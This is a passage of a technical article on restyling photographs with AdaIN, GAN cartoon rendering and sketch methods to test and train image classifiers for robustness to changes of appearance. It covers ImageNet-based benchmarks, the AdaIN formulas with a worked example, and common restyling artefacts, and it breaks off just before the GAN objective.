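# Restyling photographs with AdaIN, cartoon and sketch rendering to test and train image models for changes of appearance

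## Why photographs are restyled to test image models

Restyling a photograph means using a program to redraw it as a painting, cartoon or line drawing while keeping the objects in it recognisable. Computer vision researchers do this to test whether an image model still works when only the look of things changes, and to make training images that might help it work despite such changes. A restyled copy that keeps the photograph's label is called a variant.

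A photograph of a tabby cat can be restyled as an oil painting with thick brushstrokes, a cartoon in flat patches of colour, and a drawing in black lines on white. A person would recognise a cat in the photograph and in all three restyled versions. An image classifier, which assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, should label all four as cats if it can recognise cats in general and not only in photographs.

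How hard it is to classify a restyled photograph depends on the list of classes. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this research, has classes finer than "cat". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that its definitions of "tabby cat" (a grey or tawny coat mottled with black) and "tiger cat" (a striped coat) overlap even for photographs. A painting may keep enough of the coat to tell the two apart, but a line drawing probably does not, so it is fair to expect a classifier to recognise the drawing as a cat but not as a tabby. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, avoided this problem by merging ImageNet's classes into 16 everyday ones, including "cat". Cartoons pose another problem because ImageNet also contains the class "comic book". Dünkel, Jesslen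 and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CNS-Bench* that this class may explain why classifiers fail so abruptly once an image becomes cartoon-like enough.

### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm feeds it labelled images and shifts the numbers a little each time so that the correct class gets a higher score. For example, ResNet-50, a standard network in this literature, scored one cat photograph in the study by Geirhos and colleagues as 71.1% tabby cat, 17.3% grey fox and 3.3% Siamese cat. Testing uses labelled images left out of training. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class scores highest, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is among the five highest.

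*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the ImageNet photographs, which come from Flickr and other search engines. Each is labelled with one of 1,000 classes, and people checked by hand that it shows that class. There are over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are not public, so most published accuracies come from the validation set.

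ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, a stack of layers made of small filters. Each filter slides across the image and computes how strongly the patch at each position matches a pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. Filters in the next layer take these feature maps as input, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) showed this by reconstructing a photograph from the feature maps of one layer at a time. Low layers reproduced the image almost pixel for pixel, while high layers preserved the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixels. Some restyling methods also work on feature maps. AdaIN, for example, gives a photograph's feature maps the mean and standard deviation of a painting's.

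### What a test score leaves open

Using a test score to estimate a model's accuracy on future images assumes that those images resemble the test images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure, using Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and the original instructions for labellers. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across a wide range of models, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and keeping only the easiest candidate images recovered the old scores almost exactly. They concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, and that the models had not simply adapted to the old test set. If slightly harder photographs can lower accuracy by eleven points, the original score is very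 weak evidence of how well a model will recognise cartoons.

A second problem is that a classifier can score well by learning regularities that training and test photographs share, and more photographs of the same kind would not fix this. In ImageNet's "planetarium" class, Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation images show one building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training images. A classifier could get most of that class right by learning to recognize that building. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) call such regularities "shortcuts" in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. Fur may be a less obvious shortcut. Nearly every photograph of a cat shows fur, in training and test sets alike, so a classifier that has learned only the look of cat fur can score as well as one that has learned the form of a cat. Redrawing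 the cat without its fur makes it possible to distinguish the two, because only the classifier that has learned the form should still recognize the cat.

### Appearance shift, and unlike what?

An appearance shift is a change in texture, colour or drawing style between training and test images while the objects and their labels stay the same. Such shifts greatly increased the error rates of ImageNet-era classifiers. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami and tattoos. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Its training data contained hardly any such renditions because ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs.

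Images like these are called out-of-distribution (OOD) when they are unlike the data a model was trained on, so the same drawing can be OOD for one model and familiar to another. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions from the web, does well on renditions, and researchers often took this as a sign that it generalises beyond its training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that renditions made up at least 7.9% of that data, or some 16 million of about 200 million web images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

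CLIP trained from scratch on 57 million natural images, with renditions filtered out, averaged 17.8% on cleaned rendition test sets. Replacing 16 million of those images with the same number of renditions raised the average to 42.1%, while accuracy on photographs fell slightly, from 39.7% to 38.6%. Since only the mixture changed, this is strong evidence that much of CLIP's skill with drawings comes from training on drawings. The gap stayed steady as the training sets grew from 4 to 57 million images, but applying the result to far larger sets is an extrapolation.

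Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 image sets, including sketches and painted-over photographs. By 2021 the best models matched or beat people on most of the sets, though the people saw each image for only a fraction of a second. The largest gains came from larger training sets. The image sets were built to be out of distribution for models trained on ImageNet, but some of them may not be out of distribution for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images.

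Some styles also differ more from photographs than others. *COCO-O* (2023), a test set for programs that locate objects, orders its image types by how much colour, texture and shape detail they lose, from bad weather through paintings, handmade objects, cartoons and tattoos to sketches. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), scores for a CLIP model trained only on natural images fall in a similar order: 34.1 on paintings, 20.3 on clip art, 19.5 on sketches and 0.8 on quick doodles.

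### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

Two other kinds of altered image turn up in the same literature. A corruption damages the picture. ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applies 15 types of damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities; they cover noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make one particular classifier fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich express the difference in two formulas. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with label $y$, and a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, corruption robustness is

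$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

and adversarial robustness is often written as

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

The first is an average over kinds of damage chosen without regard to the classifier. The second uses the worst addition $\delta$ whose size is below a small limit $b$.

Restyling is closer to corruption, since the painting or cartoon filter does not depend on the classifier under test, and "redraw as a cartoon" could formally be added to the set $C$. But heavy noise can hide the object, while a good drawing discards fur and shading and keeps the contours clear. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because it so often obscures the object. Earlier research cited by Hendrycks and colleagues found that people can recognise scenes from line drawings as quickly and accurately as from photographs, so a model's failure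 on a good drawing is hard to blame on missing information. The distinction between corruption and restyling is still not sharp, since snow and fog count as corruptions in ImageNet-C and as the mildest appearance shift in *COCO-O*.

### Content, style, texture and shape

Restyling presumes that one can separate what an image shows from how it shows it. Gatys and colleagues gave both halves a meaning that a computer can work with. Content is the objects and their arrangement, which they read off the feature maps of a high layer. Style is the set of correlations between feature maps. If $F_{ik}$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $k$, the correlation between maps $i$ and $j$ is

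$$G_{ij}=\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}.$$

Summing over all positions discards where patterns appear but keeps which ones occur together, such as a certain blue with a certain curved stroke. The program restyles a photograph, called the content image, by copying the look of another picture, called the style image.

Texture and shape are properties of the things depicted. The 2018 paper by Geirhos and colleagues defines a texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as a stretch of elephant skin. It defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including the inner contours that a silhouette leaves out. Researchers use shape bias to measure how much a model relies on shape rather than texture.

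None of the four terms has a sharp boundary. A single bottle has a shape, but a wall of bottles is a texture by the definition just given. Gatys and colleagues used a cubist nude that Picasso painted in 1910 as one of their style images, and broken-up shapes are a large part of cubist style. They conceded that content and style cannot be completely separated, since usually no image perfectly matches both the content of one picture and the style of another. Later methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *ALADIN-NST*, Ruta, Canet Tarrés and colleagues (2023) wrote that nobody had yet fully separated the two. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) still found recognisable objects in the "style" that an earlier system extracted from ink paintings, and claimed only minimal leakage for its own method.

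The same problem arises in sorting real images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues classed images with fine-grained texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They needed a third class, "ambiguous", for collages, images that are mostly text and other mixed cases. About a quarter of their web images fell into it at the classifiers' default settings. A robustness test can tolerate this ambiguity because it needs only a weaker condition, label preservation, which holds when a person would still give the variant the photograph's label.

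### Generated variants and collected drawings

Researchers can get a labelled cartoon of a cat either by having a program make one from a photograph or by finding one that somebody drew.

In *ImageNet-Cartoon & ImageNet-Drawing*, Salvador and Oberman (2022) restyled existing ImageNet photographs because collecting new images for a thousand classes is laborious and expensive. They made cartoons with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples, and coloured pencil drawings with simple image processing. Each restyled image keeps the content of its source photograph, such as a cat, its pose and the sofa behind it. In their tests, ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.1% on the photographs, 54.0% on the cartoons and 23.7% on the drawings.

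Those falls may be due to the renderer, though not to differences in pose or subject. A program may leave regular traces that no illustrator would produce, such as identical hatching on fur, sky and metal, so the 23.7% could reflect trouble with this program's hatching as much as with pencil drawings in general. Newer generators have other faults. Dünkel and colleagues used a text-to-image model to produce images in 14 graded shifts, including cartoon, painting and pencil sketch, but some images no longer showed the intended class. Their automatic filter caught 88% of these and wrongly discarded 12% of the good images. In a user study, about 1% of the filtered set still did not show the intended class. They also warn that the generator's biases can cause failures that look like effects of the style.

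Collected drawings are free of renderer artefacts. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr and other sources with queries such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid annotators to pick the true matches, and had graduate students check the result. They used only 200 classes, partly because renditions of strawberries are easier to find than renditions of radiators, and partly so that annotators would not have to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier. But these images have no source photographs. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that the best available baseline is the set of ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same classes. The 56-point gap in ResNet-50's error rate is therefore measured between pictures of different subjects, which may also differ in pose, framing and background. An illustrator may well draw a whole cat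 from the side on blank paper, while a photograph shows a cat half hidden behind a cushion.

Two results suggest that a large share of such a gap can have nothing to do with style. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) tested a strong ImageNet model on the real-image part of DomainNet, a collection that sorts its images by style. The model's error was 11.6% on ImageNet and 29.2% on these images, although none of them were drawings. Dünkel and colleagues found lower accuracy on a collected set of bad-weather images than on generated ones, and they attribute part of the difference to image quality, image size and noise that came along with the weather. Another drawback of ImageNet-R is that it does not record each image's style, so it gives one score for embroidery and line drawings together. Other collections do separate styles, such as the photo, painting, cartoon and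 sketch set introduced in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*.

By 2020, researchers disagreed about whether results on generated variants carry over to collected images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to modified images, including restyled ones, predicted robustness to unmodified images weakly at best. But their unmodified images were new photographs and video frames, not drawings or paintings. On ImageNet-R, where the collected images do differ in style, Hendrycks and colleagues found that training on restyled photographs cut ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 58.5%. The gain is modest, but it shows that training on pictures restyled by a program can help a model recognize pictures made by artists. It also gives a reason to test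 on both kinds, because a failure that appears on both is unlikely to be caused by the renderer's hatching or the illustrator's choice of pose.

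## Restyling a photograph with AdaIN

AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation) redraws a photograph in the style of a painting in about 0.02 seconds, fast enough to make it practical to restyle a collection as large as ImageNet. It developed from a much slower method by Gatys and colleagues, and following that development shows why a simple operation on feature maps can change how a picture looks.

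### From hundreds of adjustments to a single pass

Gatys and colleagues start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels until it resembles the photograph redrawn in the style of the painting. VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs, computes feature maps for all three images. A content loss measures how far the adjusted image is from the photograph in one high layer:

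$$L_{\text{content}}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\left(F_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $j$ for the adjusted image, and $P_{ij}$ is the same value for the photograph. A style loss measures the distance from the painting. For a layer with $N$ feature maps of $M$ positions each, it is

$$E=\frac{1}{4N^2M^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(G_{ij}-A_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $G$ and $A$ hold the correlations between feature maps for the adjusted image and for the painting. The method averages $E$ over five layers, from low to high. In each round the algorithm works out how every pixel should change to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, and then changes all the pixels a little.

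A heavy weight on style produces a texture in the manner of the painting that shows hardly anything of the photograph, while a heavy weight on content keeps the photograph easy to recognise but matches the style less well. Gatys and colleagues adjusted the balance for each pair of images.

The main drawback is that the method is slow. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, measured 14.17 seconds for one 256 by 256 pixel image. At that rate, restyling a million photographs would take one graphics card 164 days.

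A faster approach is to train a second network, a generator, that restyles any photograph in a single pass. It learns from the same kind of losses, but each generator learns the style of only one painting. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2016) reported in *Instance Normalization* that their first generator made better images after training on 16 photographs than after training on thousands. They suspected that the task was too hard for a standard network to learn, and they got much better images by replacing one type of layer.

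The old layers used batch normalisation, which shifts and stretches each feature map using a mean and standard deviation computed over all the images that the network processes together. Instance normalisation computes them for each image separately. For one feature map $x$ with height $H$ and width $W$,

$$\mu(x)=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}x_{hw},\qquad \sigma(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left(x_{hw}-\mu(x)\right)^2+\epsilon}$$

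$$\mathrm{IN}(x)=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ during training. Ulyanov and colleagues explained the improvement in terms of image contrast. A restyled image should take its contrast from the painting, so a foggy photograph and a crisp one should have about the same contrast after restyling. The generator therefore has to discard the photograph's contrast, and instance normalisation does this directly.

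### Does instance normalisation remove style?

Huang and Belongie suspected that instance normalisation removes more than contrast, because it works on feature maps and not on pixels. They tested this by training generators with instance or batch normalisation on three versions of the same photographs. On the originals, the generator with instance normalisation learned much faster. Its advantage remained large after they gave all the photographs the same contrast, so contrast was not the whole explanation. They then used an existing network to redraw all the photographs in one style, different from the style that the generators had to learn. The advantage became small, and the generator with batch normalisation learned as fast on the restyled photographs as the one with instance normalisation had on the originals.

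The simplest reading is that instance normalisation removes much of each photograph's style, so it helps little when the photographs already share the same style. Huang and Belongie attribute the remaining gap to imperfect restyling. The evidence is limited to training curves for one kind of generator, and restyling the photographs may have removed other variety along with style. Still, the result is strong evidence that contrast is not the full explanation.

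There was also a hint that the scale and shift could put a new style back in. Dumoulin and colleagues had built a single network that could produce 32 styles, with the same filters for all of them and a separate $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for each. But a 33rd style would have needed more training. Huang and Belongie removed this limit by taking the two numbers from the painting itself. If $x$ is a feature map of the photograph and $y$ is the matching feature map of the painting, then

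$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x,y)=\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y)$$

The fraction gives the photograph's map a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying by $\sigma(y)$ and adding $\mu(y)$ then gives it the painting's standard deviation and mean. If a feature map responds to a certain kind of brushstroke, for example, a painting full of those strokes has a high mean in that map, and AdaIN raises the photograph's mean to match. The formula has no parameters to learn, so it works for a painting that the network has never processed.

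### The network around the formula

AdaIN produces feature maps, and something has to turn them back into a picture. Huang and Belongie's network has an encoder $f$, the AdaIN step and a decoder $g$. For a content image $c$ and a style image $s$,

$$t=\mathrm{AdaIN}\left(f(c),f(s)\right),\qquad T(c,s)=g(t)$$

The encoder is the first part of VGG-19, up to a layer named relu4_1, and it stays fixed throughout. By that layer, three pooling steps have each halved the width and height, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels has become 512 feature maps of 32 by 32 values. Newer classifiers are not necessarily better for this job. *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) shows examples in which VGG transfers colour, texture and strokes more faithfully than ResNet. It cites earlier work that attributes the difference to ResNet's shortcut connections,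 which concentrate the feature values in a few sharp peaks.

The decoder roughly mirrors the encoder, with upsampling in place of pooling, and is the only part that needs training. It has no normalisation layers, because instance normalisation would pull every output towards a single style and batch normalisation would do the same to each batch. Huang and Belongie tried both and got higher losses and worse images, especially with instance normalisation.

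They trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs of everyday scenes and about 80,000 paintings, in random pairs. The loss again has a content part and a style part, with a weight $\lambda$ between them:

$$L=L_c+\lambda L_s,\qquad L_c=\left\|f(g(t))-t\right\|_2$$

$$L_s=\sum_i\left\|\mu(\phi_i(g(t)))-\mu(\phi_i(s))\right\|_2+\sum_i\left\|\sigma(\phi_i(g(t)))-\sigma(\phi_i(s))\right\|_2$$

The content loss measures how far the finished picture's feature maps, computed by running it through the encoder again, are from $t$, the feature maps that the decoder received. The style loss compares the finished picture with the painting in four layers $\phi_i$ of VGG-19, using only the mean and standard deviation of each map, whereas Gatys and colleagues compared all the correlations between maps.

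AdaIN cannot copy an object's outline from the painting, because it reduces the painting to a mean and a standard deviation per feature map, and these contain no positions. When Huang and Belongie replaced AdaIN with plain concatenation, which gave the decoder the complete feature maps of both images, the contours of objects in the painting showed through in the result.

For 256-pixel images, the network took 0.018 seconds per photograph with the painting already encoded, and 0.027 seconds including the encoding. At the faster speed, a million photographs would take about five hours. The method of Gatys and colleagues took 14.17 seconds per photograph, nearly 800 times as long. The single-style generators were only slightly faster than AdaIN, at 0.011 seconds. AdaIN gives up some quality. By Huang and Belongie's measure, its images matched the painting's style about as well as the Gatys method's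 did after 50 to 100 of the 500 rounds they ran.

### One channel by hand

Huang and Belongie's network also has a control for the strength of the effect. The stylisation strength $\alpha$ mixes the photograph's own feature maps with the AdaIN output before decoding:

$$T(c,s,\alpha)=g\left((1-\alpha)f(c)+\alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(f(c),f(s))\right)$$

For example, suppose one feature map of the photograph has only four positions, with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the matching map of the painting has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. The photograph's map has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.236.

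Subtracting 4 gives −3, −1, 1 and 3. Dividing by 2.236 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and adding 10 gives the values for full restyling. The values for $\alpha=0.5$ are halfway between these and the original values.

| Position | Photograph (α = 0) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.83 | 8.66 |
| 2 | 3 | 6.28 | 9.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 7.72 | 10.45 |
| 4 | 7 | 9.17 | 11.34 |

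The values are in the same order in every column. AdaIN always preserves this order if the painting's map varies at all, because it multiplies every difference within a map by the same positive number, $\sigma(y)/\sigma(x)$. If the fourth position lies on a cat's ear and gave the strongest response before, it still gives the strongest response afterwards. AdaIN therefore preserves the photograph's spatial layout, even though all four values are now close to the painting's mean.

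The sizes of the differences between values can change a lot. In the example, neighbouring values start 2 apart and end up 0.89 apart. If the painting's map were almost flat, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the same values would end up less than 0.01 apart. They would keep their order, but in practice the decoder would have very little in that map to show where the ear is.

### How Stylized-ImageNet was made

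Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN in 2018 to make Stylized-ImageNet, a restyled copy of the ImageNet photographs. They restyled each photograph once, with $\alpha$ set to 1, using a painting chosen at random from 79,434 in the Painter by Numbers collection on Kaggle. A restyled photograph of a lemur keeps its label and roughly its outlines, but the fur may have the texture of a watercolour or a charcoal study. Since the painting is unrelated to the class, the new texture doesn't help predict the label.

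Geirhos and colleagues chose AdaIN for two reasons. The first was speed, since restyling all of ImageNet with the method of Gatys and colleagues would have taken far too long. The second was to avoid using the same method for training and test images. They planned to train networks on Stylized-ImageNet and test them on cue-conflict images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another, and they had made the cue-conflict images with the slower method. If they had used that method for both sets, a network might have done well on the test by getting used to the method's peculiarities.

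In *Stylized ImageNet*, Geirhos supplies code that other researchers can use to build the collection. The finished copy takes up 134 gigabytes, compared with 181 for the original photographs. The AdaIN part uses Naoto Inoue's re-implementation rather than Huang and Belongie's original program. Geirhos describes the shapes as remaining "more or less" intact, a fair qualification because no step checks whether the object in each picture is still recognisable.

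### Choices for a new set of variants

Researchers restyling a different collection don't need to copy this recipe. Several of its settings suited one experiment, and later work gives reasons to change some of them.

#### Which style images, and how many

Most of the evidence on which style images to use comes from training experiments. In *Evaluation of Randomization through Style Transfer for Enhanced Domain Generalization* (2026), Eisenhardt, Schaumlöffel and colleagues restyled street scenes from a video game with AdaIN, trained networks to label every pixel in them, and tested the networks on real street photographs. A pool of 10,000 paintings helped more than a pool of 15, even when each scene appeared in three different styles from the small pool. Paintings also worked better as style images than street images did, even those from the collections used for testing.

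The visual complexity of the paintings made almost no difference to the scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions. Eisenhardt and colleagues divided the paintings into low, medium and high complexity, drew 10,000 from each group, and got scores of 32.10, 32.17 and 32.21. In individual pictures, simple paintings gave washed-out textures and complex ones sometimes added artefacts. These effects seem to average out over thousands of paintings, but they could matter for a test set that uses only a handful.

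*What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* (2020) reports that style transfer is useful for training even when the style images are not paintings, and attributes the benefit to the images' diversity rather than their artistic style. This explanation fits the street-scene result reasonably well, because thousands of paintings by many artists probably vary more than photographs of roads do.

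Testing with a smaller set of named styles lets researchers report accuracy for each style, which is hardly possible when every photograph has a different random painting. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) used 20 style classes with 40 images each, covering both art movements and natural scenes such as clouds.

#### How strong, and how many versions

At $\alpha=1$, AdaIN removes as much of the photograph's texture as it can, which suits an experiment designed to make texture useless. Lower values keep more of the photograph. For training, the best value seems to depend on the images. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) got the best results on real photographs with $\alpha=1$, while earlier work they cite had chosen 0.5 with a different restyling network. For computer-generated training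 images, they chose a random value between 0.1 and 1 for each image, because stronger restyling improved robustness but eventually reduced ordinary accuracy. A test set can also use several fixed values, which would show whether a classifier's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the restyling gets stronger.

Restyling each photograph once keeps the collection small but makes errors hard to interpret. If a classifier gets a restyled lemur wrong, the painting's style may have caused the error, or the lemur may have been hard to recognise in the original photograph. Mussard and colleagues made 20 versions of every photograph, one for each style class, so that the same subjects appear in every style. They put all versions of a photograph in either the training set or the test set, so no model could be trained on one version and tested on another.

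Storing 20 restyled versions of ImageNet, at 134 gigabytes each, would take about 2.7 terabytes. Siedel and colleagues avoided this by restyling images during training, so that a photograph can take its style from a new painting each time it is used. This made training take about 2.6 to 2.7 times as long.

#### Whether to keep the colours

AdaIN normally transfers the painting's colours along with its texture. To prevent this, Huang and Belongie first match the painting's colour distribution to the photograph's, then run AdaIN with the recoloured painting. A photograph of a green field restyled with a blue seascape then stays mostly green but gets the seascape's brushwork.

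Keeping the photograph's colours makes sense when testing texture alone, since a classifier that fails on an ordinary AdaIN image might have failed because of the colour. It also protects labels that depend on colour, since a lemon that turns orange is a poor test of whether a model can recognise lemons. Mussard and colleagues wanted to change the whole look of a picture, so they instead excluded images that people would recognise mainly by colour. The drawback of keeping the colours is that the change in appearance is milder, and real paintings and cartoons often change colours too.

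#### Image size and stored styles

Small images restyle badly. *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) reports better-looking results at higher resolution for an earlier kind of generator. A possible reason is that the AdaIN encoder shrinks a 32 by 32 pixel image, the size used in the popular CIFAR collections, to feature maps of only 4 by 4 values, from which the decoder has to reconstruct the whole object. Siedel and colleagues enlarged such images to 224 pixels before restyling, which gives maps of 28 by 28, and then reduced the results to the original size. Enlarging spreads the object over many more positions in the maps, though it adds no detail. It is better to use larger originals when they exist. Mussard and colleagues found the ready-made 128-pixel images in their source collection too small for effective restyling, so they prepared the original photographs again at 256 pixels.

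Storing the feature maps of the style images saves time because each painting passes through the encoder only once. In Huang and Belongie's measurements, this cut the time per picture by a third. Siedel and colleagues stored the features of 1,000 paintings, enough to give a photograph a different style in most rounds of training without taking up too much memory, although the formula needs only a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 512 maps, or 1,024 numbers per painting. Stored maps also let other researchers apply the same styles to new photographs without having the style images. Mussard and colleagues published their maps for this purpose because possible licensing restrictions prevented them from distributing the images.

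### What goes wrong in the pictures

Restyling often removes small objects, smears detail and adds patterns to plain backgrounds. Each of these faults can change how hard a picture is to recognise for reasons that have little to do with a classifier's dependence on texture.

Small objects disappear when the style's marks are larger than the objects. *Style-Transfer via Texture-Synthesis* (2016) shows this with a different restyling method, in photographs where people's heads are much smaller than the main elements of the style image and lose the details that made them recognisable. AdaIN probably has a similar problem, because each position in its feature maps represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A bird 15 pixels wide spans about two positions, so broad brushstrokes could easily erase it.

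Restyling removes fine detail even from large objects. In *ArtFlow*, An, Huang and colleagues (2021) showed this by restyling a photograph repeatedly with the same painting, starting each round from the previous result. After 20 rounds, hardly any detail of the photograph was recognisable. They traced the damage to two sources. The encoder's pooling steps discard spatial information that the decoder cannot fully restore, and training with the style loss makes the decoder's pictures look artistic but reconstruct the photograph less accurately. When they trained the decoder without the style loss, its content loss settled at a clearly lower value.

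The AdaIN formula itself does not cause the gradual destruction of the photograph. An and colleagues proved that it keeps the photograph's normalised content and gives it exactly the painting's mean and standard deviation. When they put the formula inside a reversible network, which can recover its input without loss, the destruction stopped.

Even at $\alpha=0$, where the network should return the original photograph, its output is not a perfect copy. An and colleagues passed an image through the encoder and decoder 50 times without using a painting, and strange artistic patterns gradually appeared. A single pass distorts the image far less, but when a classifier does worse on AdaIN images than on photographs, part of the drop may still come from the decoder. Comparing the classifier's results on the restyled images and on versions made at $\alpha=0$ would separate the decoder's effect from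 the effect of the new style.

Patterns in plain areas are the easiest fault to spot. *A Style-Aware Content Loss for Real-time HD Style Transfer* (Sanakoyeu, Kotovenko and colleagues, 2018) compared several methods and found that Huang and Belongie's produced many repetitive artefacts, especially on flat surfaces. A clear sky, for example, may fill with copies of the same small curl. *AesUST* (2022) describes messy textures in plain backgrounds for a newer method that matches regions of the photograph to regions of the painting. It attributes these to VGG's weak response to areas without texture, which leaves the method with nothing to match.

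The worked example suggests another explanation for AdaIN, which does not match regions. AdaIN adds the painting's mean everywhere, so the weakest position in the photograph's map rose from 1 to 8.66. If that map responds to brushstrokes, even a patch of empty sky now has a strong brushstroke response, and the decoder draws brushstrokes where a human painter would probably have left the sky plain.

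Some style images damage a photograph so much that it is better to drop them. Mussard and colleagues, who began with 50 search terms and 100 images for each, noticed that restyling could make the main object unrecognisable. They used an automatic filter to select the 20 styles they kept, because checking everything by eye would have been tedious.

### Why two numbers per feature map are not enough

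The remaining limit is that AdaIN treats all sets of values with the same mean and standard deviation alike. In the worked example, the painting's map had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Its four values could have been 9, 9, 11 and 11, as in a painting where a certain stroke is either faint or bold, or 9.42, 9.42, 9.42 and 11.73, as in a painting where the stroke is rare but striking. In both cases, the photograph's map becomes 8.66, 9.55, 10.45 and 11.34, which is evenly spaced as before and does not closely match either set.

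*In the light of feature distributions* (Kalischek, Wegner and Schindler, 2021) demonstrates the same problem with two sets of 10,000 values. One set clustered around a single peak, and the other clustered at both ends of the range. Methods that match only means and variances could not turn the first set into the second. A method that also matches higher moments, which describe properties such as lopsidedness and the weight of the extremes, came close when it matched five moments. Participants in a study of more than 50 people also found the images made with this method more convincing.

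AdaIN also handles each feature map separately, so it doesn't capture which patterns occur together in the painting. The correlations used by Gatys and colleagues capture this, which is probably one reason their slow method often produces better pictures. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) finds that even these correlations miss larger texture patterns from the second layer upwards.

Adding more statistics does not always solve the problem. *Stable and Controllable Neural Texture Synthesis and Style Transfer Using Histogram Losses* (2017) gives an example in which correlations do worse than the mean and standard deviation that AdaIN uses. A uniform grey area with the value 0.707 and an area with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 have the same average square, so their correlation measure is the same even though their means and standard deviations differ. Matching the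 full histogram of values made the brightness more stable but sometimes broke up small structures, and combining histograms with correlations gave the best results. Huang and Belongie suggested correlations or histograms as possible replacements for AdaIN's mean and standard deviation.

A poor imitation of Van Gogh can still be used in a robustness test if its label remains correct, but it limits what the test can show about real paintings. AdaIN changes a photograph's colours and textures and leaves its contours roughly in place, whereas a painter may lengthen a neck, simplify a hand or leave out the background. *What Can Style Transfer and Paintings Do For Model Robustness?* argues for this reason that a painting is more than a photograph with a style filter. A classifier that recognises every cat in an AdaIN test set could still fail on painted cats.

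## Turning photographs into cartoons with generative adversarial networks

Cartoons leave out more detail than most paintings. They have clear outlines, smoothly shaded areas and little fine texture, features that methods that copy the statistics of a style image reproduce badly. Chen, Lai and Liu (2018), in *CartoonGAN*, tried the method of Gatys and colleagues with frames from animated films. When they used one frame as the style image, parts of the photograph that had no counterpart in the frame came out poorly, and when they used all the frames, different areas of the picture came out in different styles. They got better cartoons by training a GAN on thousands of frames, so that it could learn what the frames had in common.

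### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced GANs in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). Besides the generator, a GAN contains a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is a real example. In the original version the generator starts from random numbers, but for cartoons it starts from a photograph.

Each round of training has two steps. In the first, the generator turns a small batch of photographs into pictures, and the discriminator scores these pictures along with a batch of real cartoons. The training algorithm then adjusts the discriminator so that the real cartoons score closer to 1 and the generated pictures closer to 0. In the second step, the algorithm leaves the discriminator alone and adjusts the generator so that its pictures score higher. It can do this because it can calculate how a small change in each pixel would change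 the score. For photographs $p$, cartoons $c$, generator $G$ and discriminator $D$, the objective is

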